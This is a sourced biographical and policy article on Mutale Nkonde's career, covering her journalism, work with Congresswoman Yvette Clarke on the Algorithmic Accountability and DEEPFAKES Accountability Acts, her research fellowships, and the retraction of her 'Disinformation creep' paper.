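# Mutale Nkonde's Career in Journalism, Congressional Policy and AI Advocacy

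## How did Nkonde move from journalism into technology policy?

Mutale Nkonde is a Zambian-born, British-raised journalist and adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. She founded AI for the People, a nonprofit that works on racial bias in technology. She also helped the office of Brooklyn congresswoman Yvette Clarke with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill to make large companies study how their automated systems affect people. Several of the best-known critics of racial bias in AI are computer scientists, but Nkonde came to the subject from television, a presidential campaign and a political consultancy in New York.

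Most published accounts of Nkonde's career are short biographies written for conferences and fellowships. The subject of such a biography usually supplies the facts, the host organization seldom checks them, and later hosts copy earlier versions, so several pages that agree may share a single source. Some introductions also contain mistakes. On Untying Knots' *Uprooting Digital Oppression*, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, a host introduced her as a former broadcast journalist and documentary filmmaker, "for which she is an Emmy winner". The prize was a New York Emmy, awarded in 2021 for a news segment on face recognition, according to the biography that the U.S. Congress published when she testified there in 2022. Her longer interviews give more detail, but she is recalling events years later, and some of the transcripts garble names and dates. The earliest detailed account, a 2014 newspaper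 profile, was written at the time but still rests largely on what she told the paper.

### What algorithmic bias is

According to the same congressional biography, when Nkonde first took the subject to Clarke's office, she complained that software used to sort résumés, help decide bail and recognise faces was biased against Black people. The general term for this is algorithmic bias, which means that a computer system produces systematic errors or unequal results for some groups of people.

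Face recognition is the easiest case to follow. As Nkonde explained in 2020 on With a Side of Knowledge, a University of Notre Dame podcast, engineers feed a program millions of photographs of faces, and the program builds a statistical model from measurements such as the distance between the eyes. (Modern systems mostly learn what to measure, but they depend on the photographs just as much.) If the engineers gathered the pictures from people around them, and those people were mostly white, the model will fit white faces well and other faces badly, even if nobody intended it. A 2018 study that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote, which Fortune (2022) called a landmark, found racial and gender bias in face recognition software. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Mutale Nknonde On How Biased Tech Design and Racial Disparity Intersect* (2021), Nkonde gave the example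 of Nijeer Parks, whom police in New Jersey arrested after a system misidentified him. Parks could prove that he had been 30 miles away, but he spent ten days in jail because he could not make bail.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't necessarily prevent bias. Nkonde said on the Notre Dame podcast that an American zip code is still a fair guide to a resident's race because of redlining, the historical practice of denying home loans and investment to Black districts. A program that uses addresses to predict who will commit a crime can therefore treat Black and white people differently without having race as an input.

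Nkonde has given slightly different explanations for all this. In a remark about Google's products quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), she blamed "societal data", which carries the biases of the society that produced it, rather than a "terrible company" or racist computer scientists. Interviewed by Roddy Schrock for *Save The World and Have Parties*, an episode of the podcast Informer, she put more weight on the people. She said that training a system mainly on white, male faces was "a blind spot of the developer", and that people who might have noticed rarely had the power to decide. The two explanations are compatible, since developers choose the data, but they suggest different remedies. Nkonde has worked on both testing products before release and changing who builds them.

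### Broadcasting and New York politics

Her own training was in the social sciences and humanities. *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile from Casa África, a Spanish public body concerned with relations with Africa, lists a sociology degree from Leeds Metropolitan University and a master's in American studies from Columbia University. She probably earned them many years apart. Nkonde told the designer George Garrastegui (2023) in *AI*, an episode of his podcast Works in Process, that she was in a graduate programme, and she quoted a professor who was teaching about the civil rights movement. She didn't name the university, but this would fit the Columbia degree, which she would then have taken well after becoming a policy adviser.

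Nkonde told Garrastegui that her first job as a writer was a freelance column in The Voice, a Black British newspaper. She wrote one article, which took a year to get into print. She then moved into television, though her biographies describe this work differently. According to her Berkman Klein Center biography, she produced documentaries for the BBC, CNN and ABC. A Fast Company event biography says only that she "worked" at those three broadcasters. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, where she later held a fellowship, mentions only the BBC, where it says she made long-form documentaries on contemporary Black British culture for the News & Current Affairs unit. Web searches turn up no programme credits or early bylines for her at any of the three. This is only weak evidence against her account, because a producer's work from that period may have left little trace online.

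On Spitfire Strategies' *Keep Me Posted*, a podcast about race and digital rights, Nkonde recalled a BBC meeting where a colleague pitched an item about a test of face recognition at the 2002 Super Bowl. Everyone in the room, including her, thought it was a joke and asked for "some real news". She told the story at her own expense, as she now spends much of her time on face recognition.

Nkonde lived in Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Japan before she moved to New York to work as a journalist. A May 2014 profile in the New York Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper, dates the move to 2005 in one paragraph and to "eight years ago" in another, so she probably arrived in 2005 or 2006. She did not take to American television news. She told Schrock that after working on long documentaries at the BBC, she had arrived in a market of 60-second clips "of people beating each other up". Any work for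 CNN or ABC probably dates from these years, but none of the biographies says when it took place.

Nkonde left journalism to work on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. A friend told her about Obama, whom she thought unelectable because of his middle name, and she ended up working for the campaign in Pennsylvania. She told Schrock that she and her colleagues there became "the Twitter team", at a time when few people knew what Twitter was. Her job was to find striking pictures and write very short headlines for them. This was journalistic work on an unfamiliar platform, and she later described it to Schrock as her entry point into technology. The 2014 profile confirms that she worked on the campaign and that it started her career in politics, but contains nothing about Twitter.

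By 2014 she had also been director of labor at Bill Lynch Associates. Lynch was an important figure in New York politics and had been a deputy mayor under David Dinkins in the early 1990s. When he died in August 2013, City Council speaker Christine Quinn (2013), in *Statement by Speaker Quinn*, mourned "one of the sharpest minds" the city's politics had seen. Nkonde's post at the firm was reported by the Amsterdam News, and no independent record of it has come to light, though a local paper that covered Black politics in New York was well placed to notice a false claim about someone so well known. One of her projects there was a public discussion at a Harlem church under the hashtag #ChangetheCode, which was about communities with high rates of school suspension and arrest rather than programming.

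Lynch's example persuaded Nkonde to start her own consultancy, Nkonde & Associates, which the 2014 profile announced. It offered to connect companies, foundations and nonprofits with the communities and government agencies they wanted to reach. For example, it would structure a request for corporate money, take a client into a meeting with officials, or help a business expand into Africa. Its first client was a line of luxury travel bags by the designer Steven Cutting. Nkonde was also planning an event with the Schomburg, a centre for Black history and culture in Harlem, about the $9 billion that Black women spend on their hair and how little of it reaches Black business owners. The Notre Dame biography lists another consultancy, Opps Management LLC, which advised companies and nonprofits on diversity and inclusion. Brokering between companies, officials and Black communities was close to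 what she would soon do at Google, though none of this work was technology policy.

### Google and Black Girls CODE

Sources disagree about when her career in technology began. Her 2022 testimony to Congress gives 2011, while the London Speaker Bureau, a speakers' agency, gives 2013, when she became a "community coding advocate". The Amsterdam News profile is hard to reconcile with either date, because it mentions neither Google nor coding, and Nkonde told the paper that fashion was "the first sector" to see the value of what her firm offered. A profile promoting a new business can leave a lot out, but it would be odd for someone one or three years into a technology career not to mention it. Perhaps the coding work began as a sideline and became her main occupation only after the consultancy opened. By her own account, she was working in the industry by 2015. According to the congressional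 biography, she worked with Clarke from that year, after the two met through her work with Google.

The nature of that work is clearer than its dates. Black Girls CODE is a nonprofit that introduces Black girls to programming. Nkonde told Garrastegui that the theory was that getting more people into the technology industry would bring economic justice, with coding as the way in, though she left open whether coding was the best way. According to the congressional biography, she acted as the organisation's liaison while working with Google New York's external affairs team. External affairs teams deal with politicians and community groups, so her job seems to have been to manage the relationship between a large company and a Black organisation, in an office that also dealt with elected officials.

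Accounts differ on whether Google employed Nkonde. Her congressional biography says she was "working with" the Google team, but also that she left Google in 2018, which suggests she was an employee. She told Schrock that she got a call from Google, and mentioned having to analyse data "in the course of working in a tech firm". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's summary places her "at tech companies in Silicon Valley", although everything else about this period places her in New York. Other accounts suggest she was not an employee. The London Speaker Bureau says she worked "opposite" Google's team, a word Nkonde also used in a 2022 interview, and she told Garrastegui that she had "done some contract work for Black Girls Code". None of these accounts gives a job title at Google.

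The more specific descriptions suggest that Nkonde was most likely a contractor or representative for Black Girls CODE, not a Google employee, and that she dealt with Google regularly and perhaps spent much of her time on its premises. "Left Google" is probably shorthand for the end of that arrangement. The difference matters a little because a former employee's criticism carries a kind of authority that an outside partner's does not. In either position, she could have seen how people in the industry reacted when somebody raised the subject of race.

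### The turn to algorithmic bias

Nkonde gave her fullest account of what changed her mind in her 2022 interview with the podcast Black Euphoria. In 2015 a Black software engineer in New York, whom she called a colleague, posted on Twitter that Google's photo software had labelled a picture of him and a friend as gorillas. Nkonde, who was already working in technology, remembered telling anyone who would listen that the label was racist, and people answering that she was crazy and that it was a mistake. This did not satisfy her, because similar cases kept turning up. She cited the scholar Safiya Noble's finding that a search for "black girls" had returned pornography, and asked what logic was driving such results.

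The dates in this account are inconsistent. Nkonde seems to place her work opposite Google's external affairs team about three years after the photo incident, which conflicts with her meeting Clarke through Google in 2015. The transcript also gives 2008 as the year she left, seven years before the incident that prompted her to think about leaving. This must be an error for 2018, the year in the congressional biography. That year also fits her recollection that, as she was leaving, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini published a newspaper article on how face recognition fails to recognise Black people.

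Reading also played a part. Accounts of Nkonde's career date her research on algorithmic bias from the 2016 publication of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the harm that opaque statistical models can do. On With a Side of Knowledge, Nkonde credited O'Neil with the point that people take mathematics to be neutral when the developer's decisions shape the model. That shows a debt to O'Neil's work in general but does not establish this book as the turning point, which Nkonde identified in the Black Euphoria interview as the gorilla label.

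Nkonde could have gone back to journalism and written about biased software, but she told Garrastegui that policy appealed to her for a practical reason. She had noticed that people who built technology products worked from check sheets and worksheets, which amounted to rules about what the product would be, and she liked the idea of helping to write the rules. At Black Girls CODE, she had also kept running into rules that would stop the industry from finding talent across the whole population. She didn't present the move as a plan. She was failing to get jobs in one place and "being thrown off teams" in another, and people in policy welcomed her. In 2018 she took a fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, to study what algorithmic systems were doing to Black people.

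## What did she do for Congress, and what became of the bills?

In April 2019, while Nkonde was a fellow at Data & Society, Clarke became the House sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. By that summer, Nkonde was advising on another Clarke bill about faked video. A bill on face recognition in housing followed. None of the three has become law, and Nkonde's part in them is harder to establish than her biographies suggest.

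### Adviser or member of staff?

In a notice for a talk during her fellowship, Data & Society described Nkonde as Clarke's senior tech policy advisor since 2016. According to her congressional biography, she had worked alongside Clarke since 2015 but approached Clarke's office about biased algorithms only after she joined Data & Society in 2018. The dates are consistent if she met Clarke in 2015, started giving informal advice a year later and took up algorithms in 2018, but no source describes that sequence. All the dates probably come from Nkonde.

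The most modest account of Nkonde's role is her own, written at the time. Nine days after the bill's introduction, Nkonde (2019) wrote in *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists* that she had been "honored to join a team" that briefed Clarke's office on algorithmic decision-making, and that Clarke became the sponsor "in part thanks to these conversations". That same month, MIT Technology Review's *Congress wants to protect you from biased algorithms* (2019) described her as a researcher "involved in the process". Later accounts give her a larger role. By 2022, her congressional biography said she had worked with Clarke's team on the drafting. A profile from Salzburg Global, a nonprofit that runs international seminars, calls her the Act's "lead advocate" in a version last updated in 2026.

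The Congressional Record (2019) shows that Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the Senate version on April 10, and TPInsights' *Black Lawmakers are in the Fight to Regulate Tech (Part II)* describes the bill that Nkonde worked on with Clarke as its House counterpart. Most of the text probably came from the senators' offices, though this isn't established. If it did, the main contribution of Nkonde and her colleagues was helping the bill win a House sponsor rather than drafting it.

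She was probably an outside adviser and never congressional staff. No known House payroll record lists her, and no known statement from Clarke's office calls her an employee. Journalists who quoted her in 2019 identified her by her fellowships, and Clarke's office identified her by her nonprofit when it published her endorsement of the latest version (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2025). She also reportedly contributed to the 2024 AI platform of the Congressional Black Caucus, the group of Black members of Congress to which Clarke belongs, but no known caucus source confirms this.

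### How the Algorithmic Accountability Act would work

The 2019 bill applied to data brokers and to companies that earned more than $50 million a year or held data on a million customers or devices, according to Biometric Update's *Bill introduced in U.S. Congress to regulate machine learning algorithms*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would write rules for evaluating the most sensitive automated systems, including their training data. Companies would carry out the evaluations themselves and correct any problems they found. They would also have to check how they handled personal, biometric and genetic information for privacy and security risks.

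Supporters of the bill often mentioned a recruiting tool that Amazon had shut down after discovering that it penalised women. If a large retailer trained a similar program on the résumés of its past hires and used it to rank applicants, the Act would require the retailer to document the program's purpose and data, and to test its results. The tests might show that the program recommended 30 of every 100 men for interview, but only 15 of every 100 women with similar experience. The retailer would look for the cause, which might be that its managers used to favour men and the program had learned to copy them. It would then have to retrain the program, change it or stop using it. The FTC would set the terms of the assessment and could act against a retailer that skipped it, but would not inspect every program.

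The New York Times opinion article *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech* called the bill a good start but said it might not be robust enough to hold companies to account. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Joshua New (2019) objected that the bill held algorithms to different standards from people, ignored the non-linear way software develops, and left out small firms that could do just as much harm. The first objection is the hardest to answer, because a manager who rejects women's applications by hand breaks existing discrimination law but doesn't have to file an assessment first. The best defence of the different standards is probably that one program can apply the same mistake to every applicant a company has.

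Nkonde told TPInsights that the bill was hardly the strongest plan to fix racism in technology, "but it puts race in the conversation", and that its value lay mostly in signalling that the subject would be on the agenda. She described a longer strategy to MIT Technology Review. American regulators specialise by industry, with different officials for cars and appliances, but technologies like face recognition are used across industries. She expected this to lead eventually to a new office or agency for advanced technologies. Only "three or four members" of Congress understood the proposals so far, but she thought the bills would move towards the political centre as others learned about them and signed on.

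### Deepfakes and housing

Clarke introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in June 2019. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made with machine learning to show a person saying or doing something they never did. The evidence that Nkonde helped with the text of this bill is stronger than the evidence for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, because several outlets described her role within months. The Berkman Klein Center's *Can you believe your eyes?* (2019) says she helped draft the bill, and MIT Technology Review's *Deepfakes have got Congress panicking. This is what it needs to do* describes her as an adviser on it.

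The bill would have required anyone who made such a fake to add a digital watermark and a written notice, and would have let victims sue. Columbia Journalism Review's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019) reported Nkonde's explanation that legislators chose to amend the law on identity theft because repealing Section 230, the obvious target, would have been difficult. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The amended identity theft law would have covered spreading a deepfake as well as misusing someone's name or social security number.

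The same article argued that this would not work. People who want to swing an election are unlikely to label their own forgeries, and the bill offered no new way of finding them. Artists and comedians would comply, but they were not the problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed and added legal objections. The bill had an exception for parody but did not specify who had to prove that it applied. It allowed criminal penalties, without proof of harm, for an unlabelled fake meant to "humiliate" the person shown, but did not define "humiliate". It also exempted federal officials acting for public safety or national security.

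Nkonde's main argument, as she told MIT Technology Review, was that deepfakes were much more likely to target women, minorities, LGBT people and the poor than politicians, and that these people would lack the money to defend their reputations. When Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office announced a new version of the bill in September 2023, Clarke argued that prosecutors, regulators and victims needed tools to fight manipulated content. These are good reasons to let victims sue when they know who made the video, but they don't address the objection that a labelling rule would have little effect on anonymous forgers.

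The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act targeted landlords who used face recognition on their tenants. Brookings' *A conversation with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (D-NY) on AI accountability* calls it a ban on the technology in public housing. The evidence for Nkonde's involvement is her congressional biography, which states that she was still working with Clarke's office when it introduced the bill.

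All three bills stalled. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) records that the House version went to a subcommittee on April 11, 2019 and got no further, and LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) shows no progress on that bill after June 28. The housing bill did not leave committee either. Nkonde then turned to storytelling to build political support.

### The 2022 hearing

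In February 2022, Clarke, Wyden and Booker introduced a revised version of the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act, which they had rewritten after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups. The new version clarified which companies and algorithms it covered, and provided for 75 more FTC staff and a public register of automated systems that make critical decisions (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2022). Under the 2019 bill, which had no such register, a woman turned down by a hiring program might never have learned that the program existed.

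On March 1, 2022, a House subcommittee took up the Act along with four other technology bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists Nkonde as one of four witnesses, with people from Consumer Reports, the search company DuckDuckGo and Florida's state police agency. Russia had invaded Ukraine the week before, and S&P Global (2022) reported that much of the discussion turned to the war.

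Nkonde argued that automated systems should face scrutiny before release, as food and medicines do, and called for access to source code. The comparison fits medicines better than food, since American regulators must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, while most foods need no such approval. Source code is also of limited use for finding bias in a system that learns from data, because the bias usually comes from the data. Testing a system's results, as the Act would require, is a better way to find it.

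The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the country's largest business lobby, sent the subcommittee a letter the same day opposing the Act. The Chamber warned of "new layers of bureaucracy and approvals" for every automated decision system and argued that only high-risk uses deserved attention. It predicted that companies would have to wait for the FTC to approve harmless software. It wanted Congress to wait until work on voluntary standards was finished, and to pass a privacy law instead.

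This looks exaggerated as a description of the bill. Clarke's office said the Act would cover critical decisions, such as those about housing, health care and education, and would require companies to assess their systems rather than seek permission to use them. When the Act returned the following year, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* contrasted it with "burdensome licensing regimes". But the Chamber's fear was closer to what Nkonde was asking for. A system modelled on the regulation of medicines would involve approval, and she soon told the Senate that companies should meet federal standards before getting permission to enter the American market.

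### Did the Act survive in a privacy bill?

Congress did take up a privacy bill that summer, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20. According to Nkonde's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she became a visiting fellow in 2023, the Algorithmic Accountability Act's language on impact assessments went into section 207 of this bill. If so, her work came much closer to becoming law than the fate of Clarke's own bills suggests.

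Section 207 had much in common with the Act. Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm, wrote that companies developing certain algorithms would have to evaluate their design before deploying them, and that large holders of data would have to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year. The evaluations would go to the FTC. This was close to what Nkonde wanted, but the thresholds were very different. According to DLA Piper (2022), another law firm, the yearly duty applied to companies with revenues of at least $250 million that also held data on more than five million people, or sensitive data on more than 200,000. Section 207 also banned discriminatory uses of data outright.

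The resemblance makes it plausible that the drafters took their wording from Clarke's bill, but they had other possible sources. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted a privacy advocate who called such language a "top priority for civil society for years". In her 2023 statement to the Senate, Nkonde cited H.R. 8152 as a model for limiting data collection and the Algorithmic Accountability Act as the model for impact assessments, but she did not connect the two. The safest reading is that she was one of many people pressing for an idea that the privacy bill adopted.

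The bill still failed, without ever getting a vote in the full House. The committee's official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), is dated December 30, four days before that Congress ended. Legislators tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, but The Record reported that a new draft had dropped the requirement for impact assessments.

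### The Senate forum

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of meetings where invited experts spoke to senators about AI. The sixth, on November 8, was about privacy and liability (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde based her contribution on product liability law, which lets people sue over defective goods and divides defects into those of design, manufacturing and marketing.

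On design, she told the senators that in most states, someone who sues over a badly designed product has to prove the defect. A person can hardly do that with an AI system, because its workings are hidden and the victim may not know that it has misused their data. She therefore wanted companies to carry out impact assessments while testing a product, so that regulators could find problems before the public did. She also wanted Congress to pay for civil servants trained to read the assessments. This was her most practical suggestion, because a report to the FTC is of little use unless someone there can judge how carefully the product was tested.

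Under manufacturing, she discussed companies that gather more information than their products need and sell the rest. Her example was Fog Data Science, which bought location data from people's phones and sold police a searchable database of those people's movements. She proposed data minimisation, the rule in H.R. 8152 that a company may collect only what it needs. This is a sensible remedy for a real problem, but "manufacturing defect" is a poor label for the problem. Lawyers normally use the term for a product that differs from its design, such as a cracked bottle, and Fog's database worked as its makers intended.

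On marketing, Nkonde argued that companies built products like ChatGPT from personal information and protected works without telling the people concerned, and that customers might wrongly assume they had full rights to the results. She proposed that developers should need permission for their source data. In support, she cited the Supreme Court's May 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a silkscreen of the musician Prince based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. She told the senators that the foundation had lost because nobody had sought permission to create the image. The ruling actually concerned only the foundation's licensing of the picture to a magazine, and the Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make it. Nkonde acknowledged that nobody had yet won such a case over an AI product.

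### The Act since 2023

By the time of the forum, Clarke had introduced the Act again, as H.R. 5628. Wyden's office supported it with new examples, including a system that denied patients pain medication because it had counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. That version did not pass either. Clarke introduced the latest version, H.R. 5511, on September 19, 2025. Nkonde endorsed it in the press release from Clarke's office, saying it would let the public make sure that AI systems worked as intended and complied with US law. AI for the People was not listed as an endorser in 2022 or 2023, although Nkonde had testified for the bill in 2022, so the lists are not a reliable record of who was involved.

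The bill has grown considerably since 2019. According to LegisLetter's *Algorithms decide who gets hired and housed*, a guide to the 2025 text, companies would have to test their systems before launch and during use, and report to the FTC each year. Smaller firms would be covered if they built algorithms for large ones, which partly addresses New's objection. The FTC would get a Bureau of Technology with at least 50 staff, similar to the new office Nkonde had predicted. People rejected by an algorithm would still have no right to appeal, as companies would only have to examine whether they offered one.

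Her other prediction, that the bills would become more centrist as more members signed on, has not come true. All 32 sponsors of the 2019 version were Democrats. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 38 cosponsors for the next version, and LegisLetter counted 28 for H.R. 5511 in May 2026, all Democrats in both cases. Republican opposition only partly explains the limited support, because 19 of the 24 Democrats on the committee responsible for the bill had not signed it either. By then, the House had taken no action since referring the bill to the committee on the day Clarke introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Even if it passed, companies would probably have about four years before they had to file a report.

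## What did she research at Data & Society, Harvard, Stanford and Notre Dame?

Nkonde did much of her work for Clarke while she held research fellowships, first at Data & Society in 2018–19 and then at Harvard, Stanford and Notre Dame. In the 2020–21 academic year she held all three university fellowships while running AI for the People, so they were probably part-time. Her main publications from the period are a short report on race in technology companies, an essay on face recognition, and a paper on disinformation and Black voters, which its journal later retracted.

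### Racial literacy at Data & Society

According to Data & Society's profile of her, Nkonde founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill, during her fellowship there. She named it after a Black mathematician who had supervised a team of human "computers" at the agency that became NASA. The profile doesn't list the speakers or attendees, so it is hard to tell whether the briefings reached many people beyond Clarke's office.

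In May 2019 Nkonde published *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* with Jessie Daniels, a sociologist who studies racism on the internet, and the computer scientist Darakhshan Mir. The report describes racial literacy as a skill that people can learn, with three parts: an understanding of how structural racism works in algorithms and online platforms, the emotional intelligence to deal with racially stressful situations at work, and a commitment to reduce harm to communities of colour.

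Suppose a team is building software to screen tenants, and one member notices that it relies on zip codes, which correlate with race. Her colleagues need the first part to see why this matters and the second to discuss it without feeling accused. For the second part, the authors described five stages, from denying that there is a problem to working to stop the harm. The third part determines whether anyone changes the program.

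The report's main example was a study by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. A colleague had typed her name into a search engine and got an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested, though she never had been. Sweeney then examined thousands of advertisements that appeared beside searches for first names. For names more often given to Black babies, such as DeShawn or Jermaine, the advertisements suggested an arrest record 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% on Google. Daniels and her co-authors wrote that this was not true of white-associated names, but gave no matching figure. They stressed that the advertising systems worked as their designers intended, but the designers had not thought about race.

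The authors argued that the industry's usual remedies were not enough. Companies said they wanted diverse staff, but Facebook's employees were 52% white, 38% Asian, 4% Latino and 2% Black. People in the industry told the authors that colleagues often used "diversity and inclusion" to avoid talking about race, discussing "background" or "experience" instead. The few Black and Latino employees then had to educate everyone else on top of their own jobs.

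The third remedy was implicit bias training, which uses a computer test to measure how strongly people associate a group, such as Black people, with good or bad qualities. The authors wrote that two decades of this had not worked, and that the idea of brains "hard-wired" for bias gave people no way to overcome it. This is the weakest part of their argument, because researchers on implicit bias don't generally regard it as fixed. The authors' own evidence that bias can be unlearned includes a 2001 psychology paper on "the malleability of implicit prejudice", which comes from the same field of research that they wanted companies to move past.

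The report also has no section on method. The authors mention conversations with people in technology and quote Safiya Noble twice from personal communication, but they don't say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. The report credits Noble with a sentence about company values that was attributed to Nkonde later that year, in a VentureBeat excerpt on the Berkman Klein Center's website (2019). As evidence that racial literacy works, the authors write that researchers have seen "real change" in medical schools. The cited works, judging by their titles, are about schools, doctoral students and nursing education, and the report gives no measurements from any of them.

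Most of the recommendations were tasks for the authors and their supporters: online videos, an assessment tool, a curriculum for computer science classes, trial workshops, more research and a meeting in late 2019. They also asked companies to examine how their products, culture and supply chains might perpetuate structural racism. Data & Society's announcement, *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (2019), presented the report as a move from implicit bias to racism "at a systems-level". But racial literacy is still mostly something individual employees learn, and a company could teach it to everyone without changing what it sells. Nkonde's work on the Algorithmic Accountability Act addressed that problem better, because the Act would have made companies test their products whatever their staff believed.

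### Projects at Harvard, Stanford and Notre Dame

The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet and society, named Nkonde a fellow for 2019–20. She planned an ethnographic study of how congressional staffers learn about AI policy, which would normally involve spending time with them and watching them work. The subject suited her, as she had just said that only a handful of members understood the bills on algorithms, and members depend on their staff for technical advice. But the study does not appear in the centre's list of her work, which runs to May 2021, and she may never have finished it. The pandemic closed the Capitol to visitors in March 2020, which would have made this kind of fieldwork very difficult.

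Most of the list is press interviews and comments. It includes six appearances by Nkonde in outlets such as NPR and The New York Times in June 2020 alone, when IBM and other companies withdrew or restricted their face recognition products. Her time at Harvard seems to have raised her public profile more than it advanced her research.

Nkonde published one essay on the subject, *Automated Anti-Blackness* (2020), in the student-run Harvard Kennedy School Journal of African American Policy. It discusses face recognition in Brooklyn, an obvious choice for an adviser to Clarke. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a housing complex there, had recently defeated their landlord's plan to control the doors with face recognition. The housing bill Nkonde had worked on dealt with the same use of the technology.

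At Stanford, Nkonde was a non-resident fellow of the Digital Civil Society Lab in 2019–20 and 2020–21. A Stanford page lists her project as Black Disinformation Resistors. She wanted to use hip-hop culture to teach Black audiences how AI systems affect the political information they see, for example by choosing and ordering the election posts in a social media feed. The lab credits her with research on the racial side of election disinformation, but names no publication from the project. The closest match is the retracted paper, which she and her colleagues tied to a campaign among Black voters in Philadelphia.

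Nkonde was a faculty fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in 2020–21. Her project was a "Facial Recognition Tool Kit", a guide for Black campaigners and other campaigners of colour. She had told MIT Technology Review in October 2019 that a federal ban was unlikely, which left much of the work to people campaigning in their own cities, so a guide was a practical idea. The institute's profile does not mention a finished toolkit. Nkonde also gave Notre Dame's Cahill Lecture in Business Ethics in September 2020, according to a photo caption in the Mississippi Free Press.

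### What "Disinformation creep" claimed

Nkonde's most disputed research appeared on January 18, 2021 in the HKS Misinformation Review, a peer-reviewed Harvard Kennedy School journal. In *Disinformation creep*, Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues (2021) studied how supporters of American Descendants of Slavery, or ADOS, used Twitter. Yvette Carnell, a former Democratic staffer, and the lawyer Antonio Moore founded the movement in 2016. It demands reparations for Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States, but not for more recent Black immigrants. Before the 2020 election, ADOS encouraged supporters to vote for Democrats lower down the ballot but to withhold their presidential vote unless the candidate offered a funded plan for reparations.

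The authors used the term "disinformation creep" for mixing real grievances with small distortions of the news until the overall message works against the people it claims to help. They argued that ADOS used breaking news in this way to discourage Black people from voting for the Democratic Party.

The authors collected 534,000 tweets from November 2019 to September 2020 that mentioned ADOS or either of two related terms. Because a collection like this is neither complete nor random, they also used 1.36 million tweets from the "firehose", a feed of all public tweets, to get accurate daily counts. They got access through MoveOn, a progressive campaign group that supported the Democratic presidential campaign and had paid salaries to five of the ten authors. They disclosed these links in the paper.

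The authors said they analysed the tweets using computational grounded theory, a three-step method. First, software groups the tweets into topics by the words they share. Researchers then read the tweets closely to identify themes, and finally machine learning tests whether the themes hold across the whole collection. The method is reasonable for studying half a million tweets, but the paper gave no results from the first or third step.

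The paper's four findings each relied heavily on a single tweet. In the first, Carnell used the phrase "borders matter" with a news story about protesters who linked immigration to the spread of disease. In another, Moore promoted a critique of the film Black Panther a few days after its star, Chadwick Boseman, died. A third tweet explained how to vote without choosing a president, and the fourth attacked Kamala Harris, the daughter of immigrants, as unrepresentative of Black Americans with roots in American slavery. The authors wrote that they had looked at news stories that caused a spike in activity and "chose the ones that best illustrated the point we wanted to make".

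It isn't obvious that any of this is disinformation. Refusing to vote for a candidate who won't meet a demand is an ordinary bargaining tactic, and the authors quoted Carnell telling CNN that ADOS hadn't encouraged anyone to stay at home. Their argument therefore depended on showing that the movement was insincere, and their main evidence was what ADOS supporters were not tweeting about. They wrote that the network showed a "lack of concern" about COVID-19, which was hitting Black communities especially hard, and that Boseman's death had "barely registered". They also called it "natural to suspect" Russian support for ADOS, although they did not base their case on this. They said they had estimated the share of automated accounts in the sample, but did not report the figure.

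### The reviews and the retraction

ADOS published a rebuttal in June 2021. According to The Harvard Crimson, the group denied manipulating Black voters into abstaining and called the paper part of a "smear campaign" by MoveOn. After the complaint, the journal commissioned a review from a Harvard researcher not directly affiliated with it. The reviewer found flaws in the method and discrepancies between the data and the reported findings, according to the HKS Misinformation Review's *Retraction note* (2021). The journal then asked Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State University, for an outside review.

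Desmarais (2021), in *Post-publication review*, identified a basic problem with the sample. It included only tweets that mentioned ADOS, so it couldn't show what supporters discussed without using the term, such as advice about masks. Desmarais therefore used two samples. The first was the part of the authors' collection that was still available, about half of it (246,793 tweets). For the second, he picked 500 accounts from that collection at random, favouring those that tweeted most, and gathered everything they had posted over the period. He then drew tweets from these at random to match the number per day in the first sample.

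Desmarais found terms related to COVID-19 in 4.6% of the tweets in the broader sample and 3.2% in the original one. For comparison, about 11% of tweets by 20 US Senate candidates in the month before the 2020 election were about the virus. He thought the ADOS figures were not particularly high but did not justify the phrase "lack of concern". They are minimum figures, because his search would have missed tweets that used other words. The samples also began in November 2019, before anyone was tweeting about the virus, so the share during the pandemic must have been higher.

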